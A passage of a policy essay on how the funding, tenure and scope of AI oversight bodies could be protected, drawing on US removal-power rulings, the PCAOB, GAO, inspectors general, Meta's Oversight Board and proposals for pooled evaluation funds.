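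*Seila Law* left an older exception in place for bodies led by several people. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court had let Congress protect the members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, from dismissal at will. Congress relied on that ruling to create dozens of similar commissions. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging misconduct. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

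Slaughter sued and lost. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who is accountable to voters, and that the president must be able to remove anyone who uses that power on the president's behalf. The FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies itself and sues companies in court.

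Roberts also denied that removal protection makes an agency independent of politics. He argued that an agency the president cannot control usually becomes more subservient to Congress, which still writes its laws and votes on its money. The courts also depend on Congress for their budget and face the same problem. But this argument does not fully support the ruling. A commissioner who depends on two rival branches has some room to offend either, but has very little room to offend the president if the president can dismiss them at any time.

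Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice, and she predicted chaos as lower courts worked out which officials it covers. The decision concerned only the FTC, but similar removal protections elsewhere are now legally precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

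### What Congress can still protect

The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect judges of specialised courts, such as the Court of Federal Claims, or lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint. It also noted that some bodies have no executive power because they only investigate and inform, in support of Congress's work.

Under current American law, an AI oversight body that only tested models and reported to Congress might still be able to have leaders whom the president could not remove at will. A body that could block a model's release or fine its developer almost certainly could not, unless it were a court.

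Congress could also try to limit presidential control by requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or some votes from the minority party. If a board has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to act, the president's allies cannot use it alone. But if the president dismisses the other two, the board cannot act at all, which may be what a company under investigation wants. The National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions, needs three members to decide cases. Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, leaving the board with two members and unable to decide cases for most of that year.

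Protection from unlawful dismissal also depends on whether officials can keep working while they challenge it in court. Wilcox and Slaughter both won orders to return to work, but the Supreme Court suspended the orders while their lawsuits continued. The Court declined to suspend a lower court's order that let Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, keep working during her challenge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The White House had dismissed her in May 2025, a day after her office released a draft report which concluded that some uses of copyrighted works to train AI would not be lawful, though nobody has proved that the report was the reason.

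### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The Federal Reserve has the strongest combination of protections of any federal regulator. It pays its own costs, mainly from interest on the bonds it owns, and sends any profit to the Treasury. Its losses since 2022 have not forced it to cut staff, because it can create the money it pays out and make up the losses from later profits. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause".

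No president had tried to remove a Fed governor until August 2025, when Trump announced that he had fired Lisa Cook. A housing official had accused her of having lied on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Cook denies this and argues that Trump's real aim is to make the Fed lower interest rates.

*Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided by five votes to four on the same day as *Slaughter*, upheld the governors' removal protection and let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. The majority found that the president had to tell her the evidence, give her a way to respond and set a deadline before deciding. It did not fully define "cause", but set a substantial threshold that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work.

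The Court's reasoning fits what Ferejohn and Kramer say about judges. The Court wrote that if any past mistake could serve as a pretext for dismissal, a governor would know it, and that knowledge would affect how the governor spoke and voted. The Court also considered the *appearance* of independence essential, since markets have to believe that the Fed sets interest rates for economic reasons.

The exception is hard to extend. The majority justified it by comparing the Fed with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress founded in 1791 and 1816 and kept free of presidential control. Justices on both sides found this unconvincing. Justice Sotomayor asked in *Slaughter* why only bodies that influence monetary policy should be exempt, and Justice Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, saw a serious tension between the two decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that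 the Court may now look for similar founding-era precedents when other officials claim protection, and an AI regulator would struggle to find one.

Cook's position is not secure either. The Court said that Trump could try again if he followed the proper procedure, and in October 2026 he set up a committee to investigate her (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Its members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and the official he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Cook's lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made and said she would not attend (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The administration first demanded her presence in early November but has since set the hearing for 14 December, according to Talking Points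 Memo (2026).

If the committee recommends dismissal, the courts will have to decide whether these allegations are a good enough cause, a question they avoided in June. A right to a hearing protects an official much less if the person who wants the dismissal can choose the panel. That right has still kept Cook in office for more than a year since Trump first tried to remove her, and he could not use the Fed's budget to put pressure on her instead.

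### Compulsory fees for inspecting auditors

The closest American model for a pooled levy is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom showed that auditors had missed or tolerated serious wrongdoing by the companies that paid them. The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit corporation. It inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets, writes auditing standards and can punish firms that break them.

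Listed companies must pay most of the costs of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in proportion to their market value. A company with 1 per cent of the contributing companies' total market value pays about 1 per cent of the companies' share. Neither the company nor its auditor can withhold the money if the PCAOB criticises the auditor. The weak point is that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its five board members.

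The 2002 law let the SEC remove board members only for good cause. An accounting firm and a group opposed to the law argued that this was unconstitutional because the president, in turn, could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court agreed 5–4 that two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection but left the rest of the law in force, so the PCAOB kept its fees and powers.

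The SEC has pushed out PCAOB chairs under both parties. In 2021, under Democratic leadership, it dismissed William Duhnke. In July 2025 his successor, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new Republican chair. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget of about $362 million, down 9 per cent from about $400 million, and sharply cut the pay for board seats. The Constitution forbids cutting the pay of sitting federal judges.

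The House went further in May 2025 and voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The clause was part of the same bill that cut the CFPB's money, and it was dropped because the Senate's parliamentarian found that it too broke the rules for budget bills. The PCAOB survived partly because its opponents had chosen a fast procedure that did not allow for abolition. Congress could still abolish the PCAOB through an ordinary law, though that normally takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes.

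Critics of the PCAOB make a serious case that it duplicates work the SEC could do, and that listed companies pay for a body over which voters have little control. Moving inspections into the SEC would not necessarily weaken them, but it would probably make their funding depend on the SEC's yearly appropriation, and the levy exists to avoid that dependence.

The levy also doesn't stop auditees from influencing inspectors with the prospect of a job. From 2015, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB who brought or obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff used the lists to improve their paperwork before the inspectors arrived. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018, and KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle with the SEC. This happened even though nobody had threatened the PCAOB's income. An inspector who hopes to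 work for an auditee has a reason to please it no matter who pays the inspector's salary, and AI companies can offer evaluators much more money than accounting firms offer inspectors.

### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

Two other kinds of watchdog examine the government itself. Inspectors general audit and investigate the departments in which they work, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the whole government for Congress. Congress funds both through yearly appropriations, but they depend on different people, which has made a large difference since 2025.

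The president may dismiss inspectors general for almost any reason, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, under a 2022 law, a detailed explanation for each dismissal. On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email without doing either. Eight sued, and in September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that the dismissals had plainly broken the law. She refused to reinstate the inspectors general because Trump could then give notice and lawfully dismiss them 30 days later.

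Cook also complained about procedure, and she kept her job. Her case differed because the president needs a good reason to dismiss a Fed governor, so a hearing might change the result. A duty to give notice, with no restriction on the reasons, can at most delay a dismissal. The notice was meant to give Congress time to object, but in 2025 the majority in Congress had little wish to do so.

The inspectors' money proved vulnerable too. They share a council that trains staff and runs websites where people can read reports and report fraud. On 1 October 2025 the White House budget office, which Vought also leads, withheld the council's funds, and several of the websites went offline. The office released part of the money after Republican senators objected. By law, an inspector who thinks the president's budget proposal would seriously hinder their work can tell Congress so. This gives inspectors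 some protection while the budget is under discussion, but the White House withheld these funds after that stage.

GAO is better protected from the president because it belongs to Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. Only Congress can end that term early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for stated causes. In 2025 GAO issued several decisions finding that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money, including funds for electric vehicle chargers. When the administration's cost-cutting team asked to place staff inside GAO, GAO refused, saying it was not part of the executive branch.

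The president could not dismiss the comptroller general for any of this, but his allies in Congress could cut GAO's budget. In June 2025 a House committee proposed reducing it from $812 million to about $415 million and barring GAO from suing the administration over withheld funds without Congress's approval. Democrats called the proposal retaliation, while Republicans presented it as a saving. Congress kept the budget at $812 million in the final act in November.

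GAO's case supports part of the argument Roberts made in *Slaughter*. GAO is independent of the president but depends on Congress, which is also its main customer. This dependence did little damage in 2025 because the Senate did not accept the House's cut. If one faction had tightly controlled both chambers, the yearly funding vote would have been enough to impose it. GAO also loses the protection of its head's 15-year term when that term ends, as Gene Dodaro's did in December 2025. The president chooses the successor with the Senate's approval, though a commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates.

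### Meta's irrevocable trust

A company can protect an overseer's money more firmly than a legislature can, because it can give the money away. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, which the company cannot take back, to pay for an Oversight Board. The board decides whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts, and Meta must carry out those decisions unless doing so would break the law.

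Members also have a good deal of job security. They serve three-year terms, which the trustees can renew. Meta chose the first trustees, but it cannot end a member's contract without the trustees' consent. Under the board's charter, the trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for decisions about content.

These protections have held. The board overruled the company in most of its early cases, and in 2022 Meta added another $150 million. But the trust's money runs out. The first $130 million was meant to last about six years, at about $22 million a year. As the balance falls, the board depends more on the company's willingness to add to it, and members who want the board to last have a reason to take that into account. A larger endowment would postpone the problem, and one large enough to fund the board from investment income alone would solve it. At a return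 of 4 per cent a year after inflation, paying out $22 million a year would require an endowment of $550 million.

Meta kept much more control over scope. It decides which kinds of content and which of its services the board may consider. Until Meta lifted the restriction in 2021, the board could hear only complaints about posts the company had removed, so nobody could ask it to take down a harmful post that was still up. The board still cannot order changes to the systems that determine which posts people see, although those systems may do more harm than any single post. It can only make recommendations about Meta's general rules.

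The company also controls much of the evidence. In 2021, when the Oversight Board reviewed the suspension of Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, it asked Facebook 46 questions. The company declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions concerned how Facebook's design had spread Trump's posts. The board had also asked about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment, but it learned that the programme covered millions of users from a *Wall Street Journal* report later that year. The board then complained that Facebook had not been fully open about the programme.

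Meta can also act before the board has a chance to advise. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April, when these changes were already in force, the board criticised Meta for making them hastily. Meta was not obliged to wait for the board's advice, and the trust's money did not change that.

### Which protections failed

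| Body | Money | Tenure | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Partly failed: Congress cut the cap by 46 per cent, and the acting director refused to ask for money until a court ruled against him | Failed in 2020 | Legal powers intact, but the acting director stopped most work |
| PCAOB | Mostly held: the levy continues, but the SEC cut the budget | Failed in 2010 | Held: the House's attempt at abolition failed |
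| Inspectors general | Partly failed: the White House withheld their council's funds | Failed in 2025 | Legal powers intact |
| GAO | Held: Congress did not adopt the proposed cut | Held | Held |
| Federal Reserve | Held | Has held so far; Trump is trying again to remove Cook | Held |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Held, while the trust lasts | Held | Weak from the start: Meta sets it |

Funding protections failed worst at agencies whose leaders had already lost their protected tenure. The CFPB's protected funding was useful only if its director wanted to use it, and after 2020 every president could appoint a director who did not. The PCAOB avoided this weakness because companies owe its fee whoever sits on the board, but the SEC could still replace the board's members and shrink its budget. Melton and Ginsburg found that protections for judges in different countries also depend on one another.

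These cases show that an opponent is likely to target whatever a body's protections leave exposed. Trump could not cut the Fed's budget, but he tried to remove a governor. The House could not easily remove the comptroller general, but it proposed halving GAO's budget. Meta had given up control of its Oversight Board's money and membership, but it could still decide what the board saw. These cases are not enough to estimate how often each protection will fail, because five of the six bodies are American and most of the pressure came from one administration.

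## Does the precedent of the courts carry over to AI oversight?

The precedent carries over in part. The history of the federal courts is a good reason to give individual evaluators secure posts and a fair reason to let elected politicians set the rules that a licensing body applies, but a poor reason to let a body's income depend on what it reports. Ferejohn and Kramer discourage direct borrowing because, they write, there is no one true model of judicial independence, and the effect of each protection depends on all the others.

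### Three readings of the history

The most reassuring reading is that dependence on Congress is tolerable. The courts have relied on Congress for money since 1789 and still rule against presidents and majorities, so an AI oversight body could presumably function on a yearly budget too. The 2025 shortages fit this reading fairly well, since Congress repaired most of the damage within a year.

But the courts' independence was not secure at first. Jefferson's Republicans abolished the new appeals courts and impeached Justice Samuel Chase for making political speeches from the bench and running partisan trials. The Senate acquitted Chase, and the custom against removing judges for their rulings took hold only afterwards. The Karsh Institute at the University of Virginia, discussing watchdogs such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), attributes their independence to a combination of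 legal safeguards, institutional design and political norms. A legislature could give a new AI body the first two by statute, but it cannot enact norms, so the body would begin without a custom like the one that protects judges.

Looking only at institutions that survived also makes dependence seem safer than it is. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technical questions. *AI in Criminal Justice Final Report* (2026) describes both the office and GAO as agencies that gave Congress non-partisan analysis of complex issues. GAO still exists, but Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after a change of majority. The office closed without Congress having to repeal the law that created it.

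The courts can also be read as a warning. If judges whom nobody can dismiss hold back when Congress is hostile, evaluators on short contracts will probably hold back more. Research on the Supreme Court gives this some support, but it concerns whether the justices take a case or strike down a law, not whether they misreport facts. The best evidence that dependence leads people to falsify what they measured comes from Gujarat's pollution auditors, who had none of a judge's security. The courts are therefore a better warning about what an overseer will choose to examine than about whether it will misreport what it finds.

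The remaining option is to let evaluators decide independently while keeping their institution answerable to elected politicians. This is close to the system that Ferejohn and Kramer describe, and it is the most useful reading of the precedent for someone designing an oversight body. But it works for the courts partly because Congress's powers over them are too blunt to target a single ruling. An AI company or a ministry that ends a six-person evaluation loses only one report, quite possibly the one it wanted to suppress. In a body that small, an attack on the institution is also an attack on the individual evaluators, even if their contracts look secure.

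### When the funder is also the auditee

Congress has a fairly mild conflict of interest in funding the courts that review its laws. It is seldom a party to a lawsuit and loses no income when the Supreme Court strikes down a statute. It can often pass a different statute, and many of the members who voted for the original may have left office by then. An AI developer that pays its own evaluator has much more at stake, because an adverse finding could delay its main product.

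Public money removes this direct conflict when the auditee is a private company, but governments have interests of their own. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) points out that governments regulate AI companies they also depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes.

In the first half of 2026, the American government was a customer, an opponent and a regulator of Anthropic. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) recounts two episodes. In February, Anthropic refused some contract terms that the Department of Defense wanted. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign entities, and a federal court blocked the designation. In June, three days after Anthropic launched its most capable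 models, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered it to stop giving foreign nationals access to them, which in practice meant withdrawing the models from everyone. According to Anthropic, the order did not explain the security concern in any detail.

Lutnick may have had good reasons for the order. But if Congress had asked CAISI, the government's testing body, whether the evidence justified it, CAISI's director would have had to assess a superior's decision.

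The conflict is greatest when a government builds AI or uses it in its own work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that auditors inside a federal agency may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams whose AI systems they review, and it recommends adding outside scrutiny from GAO and inspectors general. It also suggests a central review of the most important systems, which the White House budget office could run. That office is outside the agencies it would review, but it is still part of the executive branch.

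Bodies that supervise intelligence agencies have long had this problem. *Features of oversight bodies* records complaints that governments choose their members opaquely and bury their funding in ministries' general budgets. When the European Court of Human Rights decides whether a supervisory body is independent, it considers the members' legal status and how they were appointed. It has accepted bodies of members of parliament from both the majority and the opposition, and bodies of people qualified to be judges.

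"Government funding" therefore covers two different arrangements. A ministry may pay for an audit of its own AI, which makes it both funder and auditee, or a legislature may pay for an audit of the ministry's AI, which keeps those roles separate. The legislature can also use its control of funding to obtain information. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures attach conditions to the money for military AI, including a register of important decisions. The government could classify the contents of an entry but could not hide that the entry existed. The separation between legislature and ministry protects an auditor less when one party firmly controls both.

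### What the courts have that evaluators lack

| | Federal courts | New AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Protection beyond the reach of ordinary law | Judges' tenure and pay | None |
| Public standing | Two centuries old, though opinion now divides by party | A few years old and already in dispute |
| Effect of a decision | Binds the parties | Informs people who may or may not act |
| Who needs the service | Anyone who wants to enforce a contract or punish a crime | Anyone who doubts a developer's own account |
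| Alternatives | Usually none | A developer can often invite another evaluator |

The Constitution's minimum protections for judges matter because they limit what Congress can do to judges in a dispute. A statute or contract can promise an AI evaluator the same security, but a later majority can rewrite the statute, and a company can decline to renew the contract.

Only courts can issue binding judgments, which also makes defunding them politically risky. If Kansas legislators had carried out their threat to defund the state's courts, their own voters would have noticed at once. Few voters would notice if an AI testing institute closed for three months, so a funder can punish an evaluator with much less political risk than a legislature takes in punishing a court.

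Even binding judgments depend on other people to carry them out. According to Ferejohn and Kramer, President Dwight Eisenhower seemed to have little enthusiasm for the Supreme Court's orders to desegregate schools but finally acted to make states obey them. Desegregation still made little progress until a later president and Congress took up civil rights. The Court's standing helped it win Eisenhower's support. An AI evaluator that reports findings a government dislikes has no comparable standing.

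Private overseers can acquire standing, though. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread about them, published what it found, and suspended or expelled banks that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this as supervision that the banks first agreed to among themselves and legislators later wrote into law. The example is encouraging for evaluators who now work under private contracts, but they cannot impose any penalty, let alone one as serious as expulsion from the clearing house.

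### What other writers have made of the comparison

Few writers have compared AI oversight bodies with courts, and those who have focus mostly on legitimacy rather than budgets. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes building principles of judicial review into the design of AI systems. Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) goes further and proposes "AI Courts" to hear complaints that an AI system had broken a constitution written with public participation. Developers would use the resulting precedents to train later models.

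According to Abiri, constitutional courts owe their legitimacy to professional expertise, principled reasoning and their place in the political community they serve. AI evaluators have expertise and can publish their reasoning, but their place in a political community is much weaker, especially when a company has invited them and private donors pay them.

The comparison with courts is far more common in writing about Meta's Oversight Board than in writing about AI oversight. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, likened the board to a supreme court before it existed. In *Facebook's "Oversight Board"*, Douek (2019) predicted that the board would struggle because it had no established legitimacy to draw on and because the company could narrow its jurisdiction or abandon the board altogether.

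Douek drew the second point from research on courts in authoritarian states. A ruler may promise to obey a court, but everyone knows the ruler can change the rules. The court doesn't restrain the ruler while obedience is in the ruler's interest, and it can't enforce the promise after that changes. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that invites evaluators and may later ask them to leave. It applies less to Congress, which cannot repeal Article III by itself.

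Douek also saw advantages in a weak body. In some countries, courts can declare that a law violates the constitution, but the legislature may overrule them by an ordinary vote. Such a court can still expose problems that lawmakers overlooked or kept putting off, and it makes them give their reasons in public. An AI evaluator could be useful in the same way if a developer could openly reject its recommendations but could not alter its findings.

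Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta has at least partly adopted roughly 75 per cent of the board's more than 300 recommendations, which is some evidence that non-binding advice can work. The count is the board's own, and it does not show how many of the changes Meta would have made anyway. Yoshino and Lemos urge AI companies to set up bodies with protections much like a court's: funding that the company cannot take back, and fixed, staggered terms with removal only for cause.

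Other writers think the word "court" is harmful. Hertie School's *Metaphors matter* (2021) argues that it lends a company's creation the authority of a public institution, and that research on industry self-regulation would be a better guide. *Constitutional metaphors* (Cowls, Darius and colleagues, 2024) traces how the "supreme court" label spread and connects it with efforts to legitimise platforms' power. Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Review via Facebook's Oversight Board* (2021), by contrast, describes the board as essentially an adjudicator. *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point* defends the board with qualifications but favours platform adjudicators that resemble juries, because the work requires local knowledge more than legal expertise.

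The objection to the label is sound, and it applies equally to calling embedded evaluators "supervisors" when they cannot order a company to do anything. But the objection does not rule out learning from courts how a funder's power affects the people it funds, since judges, bank examiners and industry boards all face that problem.

### Finding facts and making binding decisions

Restraint can protect a court's democratic legitimacy because courts can overrule elected officials. That reason doesn't apply to an AI evaluator that only reports facts, and if the evaluator holds back, it keeps information from the people who have to decide.

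Suppose a test finds that an AI model helped untrained people complete a dangerous laboratory procedure in 12 of 40 attempts, and a cautious licensing body approves the model anyway, with extra safeguards. Legislators can read the result, decide that the approval was reckless and change the law. But if the evaluator is worried about its budget and reports only that the risk was "manageable", legislators will not know that there is anything to argue about. An evaluator may have good reason to keep some details from the public, such as which step of the procedure the model made easier, but it can give those details to a smaller audience without softening the result.

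Ferejohn and Kramer argue that judges need protection from politicians whether they are finding facts or making law. But much of their case for political accountability rests on the choices that law leaves open, and this has little bearing on a factual question such as whether a model succeeded 12 times. Evaluators can be biased, as judges can, but having a second team repeat the test is a better remedy for a biased measurement than threatening the first team's budget.

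American constitutional law draws a similar line. At the time of *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), congressional leaders had chosen most of the Federal Election Commission's voting members. The Supreme Court held that the commission could investigate and inform, as a committee of Congress might, but could not enforce the law while Congress picked its members. The Court repeated this distinction in *Trump v. Slaughter*, in a passage five justices joined.

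It is unclear how much protection this gives a fact-finding body. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court let Congress protect an independent counsel, who investigated senior officials, from dismissal without good cause. *A President Unbound* suggests that *Slaughter* has in effect overruled such precedents. But unlike an AI evaluator, an independent counsel could also prosecute.

Freedman's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* bases a policy proposal on the same distinction. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), and so has an interest in the answer. The proposal is to "insulate the facts" by having CAISI and competing private IVOs measure what AI systems can do, while elected institutions decide how safe is safe enough and when to fine a company or halt a release. An IVO that stopped being independent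 would lose its accreditation.

That last safeguard depends on who grants the accreditation. If the Commerce Department grants it, an administration could withdraw accreditation from an IVO whose results it disliked. A reader commenting on Freedman's article noted that the government had just forced two models off the market without waiting for any consensus among testers, and asked why it would respect a measurement it found inconvenient. Nothing in the proposal would compel it to, but published measurements would at least let Congress and the public see what the government had ignored.

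The line is also less clear in practice. Evaluators choose which dangers to test for, how hard to push a model and what counts as success. If a law forbids the release of any model that fails a particular test, the tester's result is in effect the ruling. Politicians then have a strong claim to decide what the test should be and where to set the pass mark, but still no good claim to influence the score.

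Elected politicians therefore have a better claim to control a licensing body than to control an evaluator, but that claim is much stronger for the body's general rules than for its individual decisions. Politicians who decide individual cases may bend the rules for friends, which is why judges are independent. Wilf-Townsend warns that a few very large AI companies could trade favours with the government. Officials who are harsh to Anthropic this year might be generous to it, or to a competitor, the next. Such bargains would be easy if a licensing body's political superiors decided each application.

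### The case for leaving the purse with a legislature

Expertise in testing models for deception does not give anyone a mandate to decide how much public money such tests deserve, or whether deception matters more than discrimination in hiring. British ministers were choosing among public priorities when they announced that the UK AI Security Institute would not focus on bias. They may have chosen badly, but voters can remove them for it, and could not remove a panel of experts with a permanent income.

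Chief Justice Roberts gave a constitutional version of this argument in *Slaughter*. He reasoned that spreading power among many officials also spreads accountability, and that voters need to know whom to thank, blame and dismiss. He was defending the president's control, but the same reasoning supports a legislature's control over the budget of a body whose main job is to inform it.

Oversight bodies with secure funding can also become timid or fall under the influence of the people they oversee. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, is funded by charges on the firms it supervises, so it does not need a yearly vote from parliament. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that FINMA had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, yet never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A guaranteed income would let the small circle of AI evaluators pursue its own priorities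 indefinitely, even if it was too friendly to the companies or too alarmed about them.

European experience with courts points to the same trade-off. In *The Case for Judicial Councils as Fourth Branch Institutions*, Kosar, Sipulova and Kadlec (2024) observe that Europe has put judicial independence ahead of accountability. This has not always led the public to trust the courts, as the low ratings of Croatia's courts suggest.

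Political control can also correct real abuses. Ferejohn and Kramer describe Chase's impeachment as a turning point, after which judges stopped acting as open partisans on the bench. They argue that Congress has power over the courts' budget and jurisdiction for a reason, and that the courts occasionally need reminding of it. An AI evaluator that kept publishing alarming conclusions on thin evidence would need correcting too, and a legislature would be better suited to do that than the companies the evaluator had alarmed. Even Wilf-Townsend, who wants more insulation from politics, does not think absolute independence is a worthwhile goal.

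This is a strong case for letting a legislature decide how much to spend on AI oversight and what the money is for, but it does not show that public funding prevents capture. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress funds, let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. A mandate to set priorities also does not include a right to suppress results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors who are free from political as well as commercial influence, and a legislature can respect that and still choose what they audit.

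A legitimate budget cut and a reprisal can look identical. One legislator may vote to reduce an institute's budget because its tests are out of date, while another votes for the same cut because last month's report embarrassed a company in their district. Both will say that they are saving money, and the institute's staff will have to guess which motive was behind most of the votes.

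## How could funding, scope and tenure be arranged for an AI oversight body?

Most recent proposals would have AI developers pay for oversight without letting them choose who carries it out. They differ over whether developers would have to contribute and who would assign the evaluators. They are less specific about who could cut the funding or dismiss the people in charge, even though opponents of the CFPB and the PCAOB attacked those bodies on these points.

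### A compulsory fund with its own administrator

Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed plan. A law would require AI companies to pay fees in advance into a single fund, on a sliding scale based on how much evaluation their systems need. A designation body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator would collect the fees, assign an IVO to each evaluation and pay it. The administrator would operate under the designation body but have separate governance that excludes both companies and IVOs.

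IVOs would compete for an evaluation by submitting a plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms, would first reject inadequate plans and then compare the costs of the rest. The company could challenge the chosen IVO by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. While few IVOs are qualified, however, a company could in effect choose its evaluator by successfully challenging all the others.

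The administrator would pay in stages, such as when the IVO finishes collecting data and when it submits its final assessment. It would not receive the findings, so it would have little opportunity to reward or punish them. It would divide the fund into five accounts:

1. Core verification pays for the planned evaluations.
2. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, retests after a company fixes a fault, and responses to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto its use.
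3. Shared methods and new entrants covers training and time-limited grants for methods that anyone can use.
4. Public reporting pays for publishing combined findings from many evaluations.
5. Administration and oversight covers security, appeals and financial audits.

The reserve could pay for rechecks like those the Gujarat experiment relied on, and the third account could enlarge the small pool of evaluators.

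The plan's main weakness is its exposure to political pressure. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, so a hostile government could use that approval to shrink the budget. The designation body's quality reviews would also influence which IVOs get future work, and a serious failing would pause new assignments. A designation body under political pressure could therefore deny work to an unwelcome IVO by calling its reports deficient. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that insulating this body from political shifts may be wise, but they do not specify how.

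### Funds that companies join voluntarily

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that could start without a new law. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Each company might then contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the top companies in 2025, that share came to between $10 million and $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel.

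Tying contributions to investment lets the fund grow with the industry. But if companies halved their investment after a market crash, the fund's income would halve too, even though the models they had already built would be no safer. A company could also stop contributing after a critical report.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want evaluators inside AI companies to become supervisors, with the power to stop a large training run or a release, and they would pay them from a pooled fund. They also propose a smaller body to judge companies' public answers about who can stop a dangerous system. It would not test models, but its rules on money and tenure are more precise than those in the other plans:

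- Participating companies and large investors pay a levy into an account that someone else manages at arm's length.
- They commit two years' funding before the body publishes its first judgement.
- No contributor supplies more than 20 per cent.
- Five to seven members serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members can remove one.
- A funder sees a judgement before publication only if the judgement is about that funder, whose response then appears beside it unchanged.

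The levy would be voluntary. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract is least binding in the cases where it is most needed. A company ordered to stop years of work could withdraw from the agreement or move the work to another country. They regard the contract as a way to build experience while legislators write a law.

### Limits on what an auditor may earn from one client

If developers keep paying their own auditors, rules can at least limit how much an auditor depends on any one of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditing firms avoid earning a material share of their income from any single client. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's yearly fees. Illinois's new audit law already requires auditors to be financially independent of the developers they examine.

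These thresholds are hard to meet in an industry with so few developers. An auditor with equal-sized clients needs at least ten to keep each at 10 per cent, or seven to stay below 15. If an auditor charged five developers $10 million each, it would need another $50 million from other clients to bring each down to 10 per cent. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors may need customers outside the industry. Auditors would have to find those customers without selling consulting to the companies they audit.

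*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. Because the field is small, a developer's recent employees could still do narrow technical work on an audit that someone else leads. The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit, but it recommends no particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

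A revenue limit would also miss dependence on access. METR, which takes no fees from developers, would pass at any threshold.

### Reviews that a regulator orders

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, can order a "skilled person" review when it is worried about a particular firm, in which an independent expert examines the problem and reports on it. Kalkar and colleagues explain that either the FCA or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases. If the firm chooses the expert, the FCA must approve the choice.

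An AI regulator with this power could act on a specific suspicion without waiting for the next scheduled audit. For example, if it thought a developer's monitors were missing dangerous behaviour, it could order a review of them at the developer's expense, so nobody would need to maintain a large fund for such reviews. But a review happens only if the regulator orders it, so a government could prevent an awkward finding by pressuring the regulator not to order one.

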